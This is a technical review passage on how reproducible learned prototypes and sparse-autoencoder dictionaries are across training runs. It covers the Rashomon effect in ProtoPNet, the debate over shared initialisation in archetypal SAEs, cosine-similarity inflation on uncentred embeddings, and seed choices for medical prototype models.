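Researchers call the existence of many different models with nearly the same accuracy the Rashomon effect. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that such models can differ in ways that overall performance does not reveal. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, explored this effect in ProtoPNet. Searching through every possible encoder and set of prototypes would be infeasible, so they trained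 one model, fixed both, and varied only the weights w of the final layer. If w* is the best set of weights, ℓ the loss and θ the highest loss they accept, the acceptable models approximately satisfy

$$\ell(w^*)+\tfrac12\,(w-w^*)^{\top}H\,(w-w^*)\le\theta .$$

The matrix H describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. If the loss may rise by 0.01, the weights can move by only 0.1 in a direction where H has the value 2, but by 1 in a direction where it has the value 0.02. Flat directions like the second can arise when two prototypes give similar information, because the model can use either one.

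Donnelly and colleagues removed up to 100 randomly chosen prototypes from models of birds, cars and dogs, and adjusted the remaining weights. Accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. In one example, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another that looked fairly different. The user would see a different reason for the prediction, even though the encoder and the remaining prototypes had not changed. But some prototypes were essential. In a model for skin lesions, removing one prototype despite the method's warning lowered accuracy from 70.4% to 57.9%.

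This shows that accuracy does not determine the explanation, but it does not measure how often training runs disagree. With the encoder and prototypes fixed, finding the best final-layer weights is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a worse local optimum. Retraining only that layer could therefore give nearly the same weights each time, even though many other weights would be acceptable. Training the encoder is not a convex problem, so separate runs of the whole network can differ more.

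### How the number of prototypes affects agreement

Using more prototypes describes the data in finer detail, but the prototypes are usually harder to reproduce. Suppose 30 photographs have embeddings spread evenly at random between 0 and 1. Two prototypes, 0.5 apart, divide them into groups of about 15. If the borders between groups stay fixed, a new sample typically moves each prototype by about 0.037, or 7% of the distance between them. With ten prototypes, each group has about three photographs and neighbouring prototypes are only 0.1 apart. A new sample then typically moves each prototype by about 0.017, or 17% of that distance. In practice the borders would also move, which can make the prototypes even less stable.

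Ten prototypes describe the photographs better than two: the average squared distance from a photograph to its nearest prototype is about 25 times smaller. But with ten, it is also easier to mistakenly match a prototype from one run with a neighbour of its true counterpart in another.

Sparse autoencoders, whose vectors are learned by gradient descent, show the same pattern. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared autoencoders trained with different seeds and counted how many vectors from one run had a match in the other.

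| Vectors per autoencoder | Matched vectors | Share matched |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 470 | 91.8% |
| 4,096 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The largest autoencoder reproduced far more vectors in total, but only slightly more than half of its vectors reappeared in the other run. It also used twice as many vectors at a time as the smaller ones, so its size may not explain the whole drop in that share.

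*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used a much smaller autoencoder, with 15 vectors, to study a language model. Across five seeds, an average of 93.3% of the vectors had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7. The study contrasts this with about 30% for large autoencoders. The share ranged from 80% to 100% across pairs of runs, although the final losses were nearly identical (0.693 to 0.695). An autoencoder normally leaves the network it describes unchanged, so these results suggest that gradient training can also have high refit stability when there are few vectors.

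The effect also appears between different encoders. *SEMASIA* (2026) computed centroids for two vision transformers with different pretraining data and compared them by the images assigned to each. With few centroids, nearly every one had a single counterpart in the other model, but with more, several centroids in one model could correspond to the same centroid in the other. For example, one encoder might have separate prototypes for perched and flying woodpeckers where the other has one prototype for both.

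Using fewer prototypes doesn't always reduce accuracy. When Donnelly and colleagues reduced their skin-lesion model from 21 prototypes to 12, its accuracy rose from 70.4% to 71.0%. The main drawback is a coarser explanation, since a single prototype per class can't show that a species has two plumages. Using too few prototypes can also make them unstable, as in von Luxburg's example, where three equally distant clusters are divided into two groups.

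One could therefore repeat the procedure with several numbers of prototypes and choose the largest number that still gives acceptable agreement. The agreement score must not rise simply because there are more prototypes. Nellen and colleagues note that the V-measure, another score for comparing clusterings, has this bias.

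## Whether agreement comes from clustering or from a shared starting point

Two runs can end with the same prototypes because the data determine them or because both runs started from the same initial prototypes. This difference is central to a dispute in dictionary learning, a field closely related to prototype extraction, where researchers have compared classical methods with gradient training.

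### Dictionary learning and sparse autoencoders

Dictionary learning looks for a set of directions in the embedding space that can be combined to rebuild a network's embeddings. If the rows of A are the embeddings, the rows of D are the directions, and Z holds the amount of each direction in each embedding, the aim is

$$\min_{Z,D}\ \lVert A-ZD\rVert^2 .$$

With the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), for example, the amounts 3 and 4 rebuild the embedding (3, 4).

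*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) showed that several methods solve this problem under different restrictions. In k-means, each row of Z has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so one centre represents the whole embedding. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which Tan and colleagues used for their part prototypes, allows combinations but no negative entries. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

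A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that learns a dictionary by gradient descent. For an embedding h, it computes

$$z=\sigma(Vh+a),\qquad \hat h=D^{\top}z+b,$$

and training reduces the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ. The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. In the TopK version, it keeps only a fixed number of the largest entries, such as 20, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each embedding from a few directions. The dictionary usually has more directions than the embedding has dimensions. The network that produces the embeddings stays frozen.

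Each of these directions is one ingredient of an embedding, such as a rabbit's ear, and need not lie near any embedding, whereas a class prototype stands for a typical example. A dictionary can contain thousands of directions shared by all classes, while most of the prototype models above have five or ten prototypes per class. Training a sparse autoencoder also rewards accurate reconstruction instead of correct classification. But stability can be tested the same way for both, by running the method twice and computing the matching distance.

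### How stable the classical methods are

Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied three classical methods to images from ten ImageNet classes. They extracted directions from different subsets of 1,000 images, paired them, and measured the cosine distance between the two directions in each pair. A lower distance means the directions are more similar.

| Method | EfficientNetV2 | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 |
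|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| PCA | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.43 |

K-means scored best on this measure of resampling stability on all three networks. It also gave the least accurate reconstructions, because a single centre cannot represent a combination of features.

PCA has no random start, so repeating it on the same images would give the same directions. Its high values therefore come from changing the images. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) counts a method as stable if repeated runs give similar results, so it lists PCA as stable.

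Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to sparse autoencoders in *Archetypal SAE*. They ran each method four times on the same data with different seeds and reported the average cosine similarity of matched directions, so higher values here mean greater stability. They replaced k-means with more flexible factorisation methods because k-means always uses exactly one direction per embedding. The table gives their results for 2,000 directions on DINOv2 embeddings, and its last column shows the share of the variation in the embeddings that each method reproduced.

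| Method | Similarity between runs | Variation reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Convex factorisation | 0.933 | 55.5% |
| Semi-non-negative factorisation | 0.925 | 67.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder, basic version | 0.710 | 83.9% |
| Sparse autoencoder, TopK | 0.542 | 89.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder, JumpReLU | 0.539 | 89.9% |
| Relaxed archetypal sparse autoencoder | 0.927 | 89.3% |

The factorisation methods agreed much better between runs but reproduced less of the data. Fel, Lubana and colleagues fitted them by gradient descent too, so gradient descent alone can't explain why the ordinary autoencoders were unstable.

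They take a similarity of about 0.5 to mean that roughly half of the directions reappear in a rerun, while new ones replace the rest. The average doesn't prove this, since it would also be 0.5 if every direction had turned by 60 degrees. However, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in GPT-2, an early language model. In that study, 96 sparse autoencoders were trained with different seeds, and each direction from one run was searched for in the other 95. Many directions reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and relatively few fell in between.

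### Anchoring the directions to k-means centres

The last row of the table is the remedy that Fel and colleagues (2025) propose. They blame the instability on directions that can drift anywhere in the embedding space, so they build each direction as a weighted average of k-means centres:

$$D=WC+\Lambda,\qquad W\ge 0,\quad \sum_j W_{ij}=1,\quad \lVert\Lambda_i\rVert\le\delta .$$

The rows of C are the centres, 32,000 in the main experiments. If two of them are (2, 0) and (0, 2), the weights 0.75 and 0.25 give the direction (1.5, 0.5). The term Λ can add a small shift to each direction. k-means computes the centres first, and gradient descent then learns W and Λ while C stays fixed.

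With this change, the similarity between runs rose from 0.542 to 0.927, and reconstruction was almost as good. This looks like strong evidence that cluster centres can stabilise vectors learned by gradient descent.

Fel and colleagues also derive a bound on how much an anchored dictionary can change. If two data sets A and A′ differ by at most ε, then without the extra shift their dictionaries of k directions satisfy

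$$\lVert D-D'\rVert\ \le\ \sqrt k\,\varepsilon+2\sqrt k\,\min(\lVert A\rVert,\lVert A'\rVert).$$

But the second term remains even when the two data sets are identical. Since averaging already limits the size of each dictionary to √k‖A‖, any two anchored dictionaries built from the same data satisfy the bound, however different they are. The bound therefore gives no reason to expect two runs to agree.

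### Runs that start with identical dictionaries

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the agreement came from the starting point. The anchored runs all used the same k-means centres, and the code initially sets W to the identity matrix, so each direction starts equal to the corresponding centre. The runs differed in the order of the data and in the weights V, but they began with identical dictionaries. The ordinary autoencoders started from different random dictionaries, so the two sets of runs differed in both anchoring and starting point.

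To separate the effect of clustering from that of a shared starting point, Brzozowski and Chung also gave an ordinary TopK autoencoder the shared k-means centres as its starting dictionary. They used DINOv2 embeddings of rabbit photographs, taken from the example code of Fel and colleagues, and text embeddings from Pythia-160m, a small language model. The table gives the matching distance between two runs after training.

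| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Rabbits | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Different random vectors | 0.433 | 0.200 |
| Anchored | Same k-means centres | 0.243 | 0.170 |
| Ordinary | Same k-means centres | 0.068 | 0.112 |

The ordinary autoencoder with the shared start had the most similar dictionaries on both data sets, so the shared start was enough to produce the agreement. Anchoring reduced the agreement and also made the reconstruction worse. On the text embeddings, the anchored version reproduced 75.8% of the variation, compared with 91.4% for the ordinary autoencoder with the same start.

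In another experiment, Brzozowski and Chung compared two runs throughout training on 50 million tokens (word pieces) by measuring the average distance from each direction to its nearest neighbour in the other run. The anchored dictionaries with the shared start stayed at zero throughout. Anchored dictionaries with random weights and shifts started about 0.88 apart and ended about 0.35 apart. Ordinary autoencoders with random starts ended only about 0.17 apart.

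The anchored runs still shared the same 4,096 centres in this test, which should have helped them agree. But the random start may have put these runs at a disadvantage. If the random weights were spread over many centres, the averages would all lie close to the overall mean, and training would first have to move them away from it. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that longer training or other settings could also change the result. They tested one layer of one language model and one class of images, without searching for the best settings.

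### Agreement and convergence

Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end of training, from stabilisation, where runs with different starts converge. Runs that share starting vectors would agree perfectly even if training never moved them, so convergence is better evidence that the data determine the result. They therefore recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. A curve that starts high and falls shows convergence, while a flat line at zero shows only that the runs never separated.

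In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated artificial data from known dictionaries, using 16 combinations of dictionary size and how unevenly the directions occurred. Methods whose independent runs agreed more also tended to recover the true dictionary more accurately, with a correlation of 0.90. A shared starting point would weaken this link, because two runs could then keep the same wrong directions they started with.

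Choi and colleagues' method suggests that a procedure resembling k-means can improve agreement without a shared starting point. It alternates between finding the best combination of directions for each embedding, with the dictionary fixed, and updating the dictionary, with the combinations fixed. On real embeddings from four vision and language models, its dictionaries agreed 17.6% better across seeds than the average of six types of sparse autoencoder. The alternation may not explain the whole gain, because the method also penalises similar directions that are active together. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) improved stability with small changes to an ordinary TopK autoencoder and its training.

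Choi and colleagues add that earlier stability studies differ in dictionary size, sparsity and training procedure, so it is unclear whether the gains reported in those studies, including those from anchoring, would hold if these settings were the same.

Comparing how directions are numbered in two runs can reveal a shared starting point. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026), two training runs with different seeds produced dictionaries of 16,384 directions per layer. For over 99.5% of the directions, the best match in the other run had the same number. If the runs had started independently, the numbering would be arbitrary, and only about one direction per layer would have a same-numbered best match by chance. Both runs therefore probably began from the same dictionary, and their mean similarity of 0.93 mostly shows how little they diverged during training.

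The paper by Fel and colleagues and its accompanying blog post, *Archetypal SAEs* (2025), both predate this criticism, so neither answers it. The blog post attributes the stability to the anchoring, on the grounds that a direction can't drift away if it has to be an average of real data. One possible defence of the experiment is that computing the centres is part of the method, so anyone who repeats it with the same data and k-means seed gets the same centres and nearly the same dictionary. But an ordinary autoencoder gets the same benefit from those centres, so this defence does not show that anchoring helps.

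Anchoring may still be useful for other reasons, which Brzozowski and Chung do not rule out. Fel and colleagues (2025) made collages of four objects each and checked whether a single direction could detect each kind of object. On DINOv2, the relaxed archetypal autoencoder averaged 94.5% accuracy, compared with 81.4% for TopK and 76.8% for k-means. Bağcı and colleagues still list archetypal autoencoders as stable in their 2026 comparison of methods.

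### Cosine similarity and data far from the origin

Brzozowski and Chung also found a problem with cosine similarity. It depends only on the angle between vectors, so vectors that lie far from the origin on the same side all look similar, as ProtoPNet's embeddings did in the 2026 comparison.

Take the centres (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is

$$\frac{10\cdot 10-1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}}=\frac{99}{101}\approx 0.98 .$$

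The mean of the two centres, (10, 1) and (10, −1), is (10, 0). Subtracting it, which is called centring, gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), whose similarity is −1. The two centres lie in opposite directions from the middle of the data, but before centring, their shared first coordinate of 10 made them look similar.

The same effect can hide a disagreement between runs. The four corners (9, −1), (9, 1), (11, −1) and (11, 1) form a square that k-means can split in two equally good ways. One run might return the centres (10, 1) and (10, −1), and another (9, 0) and (11, 0). Without centring, the matching distance between the runs is about 0.005, which looks like almost perfect agreement. After centring, it is 1, because the centres from one run are at right angles to those from the other. Centring changes only this comparison and not the clusters, since k-means depends only on the distances between points.

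Brzozowski and Chung measured the average similarity between different k-means centres on real embeddings:

| Embeddings | Before centring | After centring |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m, text | 0.362 | 0.002 |
| DINOv2, images | 0.298 | −0.001 |

Fel and colleagues wrote that they had standardised their data, which would include centring, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or software library. The published stability values may therefore be too high. Any inflation is unlikely to explain the similarity of 0.927 by itself, because the average similarity between different centres was only about 0.3. The objection about the shared starting point does not depend on this problem, because Brzozowski and Chung centred the data in their own experiments.

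The k-means distances of 0.04 to 0.08 in Fel and colleagues (2023) need similar caution. The study analysed one class at a time and probably did not centre the embeddings, because non-negative factorisation requires embeddings without negative entries. Images of one class have much in common, and with a different network, Boubekki and Clemmensen found an average similarity of 0.83 to 0.87 between embeddings and the k-means prototypes of their own class. Even two unrelated centres might then be only 0.1 or 0.2 apart, so a distance of 0.07 would be weaker evidence of agreement. PCA directions are perpendicular, so mismatched pairs are not brought closer together in this way. Some of k-means' lead over PCA could therefore come from the distance measure.

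### Testing clustered prototypes fairly

The same mistake is easy to make with KMEx, because two k-means runs with the same seed and the same embeddings always have a matching distance of zero. A fair test would change the k-means seed, the images and the encoder one at a time.

Randomness can also come from sources other than the k-means seed. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a method that divides embeddings into regions around selected examples as the data arrive. Changing the order of the data changes which embeddings become examples and where the borders between regions fall. A test of this method has to vary the order, even if the software has no other random setting.

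Runs of a hybrid method can also agree because they share a starting point. Repeating only the second stage of Zhu and colleagues' method, for instance, would give identical prototypes without testing their stability. Nellen and colleagues' results are more informative because each retrained model had different neuron embeddings, so it computed its own starting centres. This means the high agreement on the marmoset retina can't come from a shared set of centres.

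Fixing a seed and keeping the best of many restarts can both make the final prototypes repeatable, but they do so differently. To test whether the best result repeats across seeds, a developer can run two batches of 100 restarts with different seeds and compare the best result from each.

Gerasimov and colleagues show how independent runs could supply a shared starting point. They pooled the directions from several sparse autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and used the directions most likely to reappear across seeds as the starting dictionary for a new autoencoder. After brief tuning, the new autoencoder reproduced nearly as much of the data as an ordinary one. One could do something similar with prototypes by running k-means from many seeds and starting the final run from the centres that recur most often, so that users see prototypes already found under different seeds.

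The results for sparse autoencoders may not transfer fully to class prototypes, because an autoencoder can combine several directions to represent an embedding. Gerasimov and colleagues found that even when individual directions did not reappear in different runs, the directions still covered much the same part of the embedding space. For example, one run might describe a plane with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another with the same pair turned by 45 degrees. k-means has less of this freedom because it assigns each embedding to one centre, so a second centre can't make up for a change in the first. It has a separate kind of instability, which occurs when different groupings fit the data equally well.

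### The case for a fixed seed

A fixed seed can still be the right choice in practice. A doctor who uses a prototype model to read chest X-rays needs the same image to produce the same explanation every time. If someone later disputes a decision, an auditor has to be able to reconstruct the explanation the doctor saw. A documented seed helps with both, and users don't necessarily need to know whether another seed would have given different examples.

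Saving the prototypes is safer than saving the seed, because a new software version or a small change in the data can change the centres k-means finds, even with the same seed. But saving them gives clustering no advantage over joint training, because a trained ProtoPNet also has fixed weights and prototypes and gives the same explanation for the same image until someone retrains it.

The choice matters more when the developer updates the model. Starting k-means from the previous centres can limit how much the prototypes change, so a user who has learned what each one represents does not have to relearn them. But if new X-rays show a different pattern of disease, the old centres may keep k-means in a grouping that no longer fits well. The developer can check for this by also running k-means from fresh starting centres and comparing the objective values. If a fresh start gives a clearly better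 grouping, keeping the old prototypes makes the explanations more familiar but less representative of the current data.
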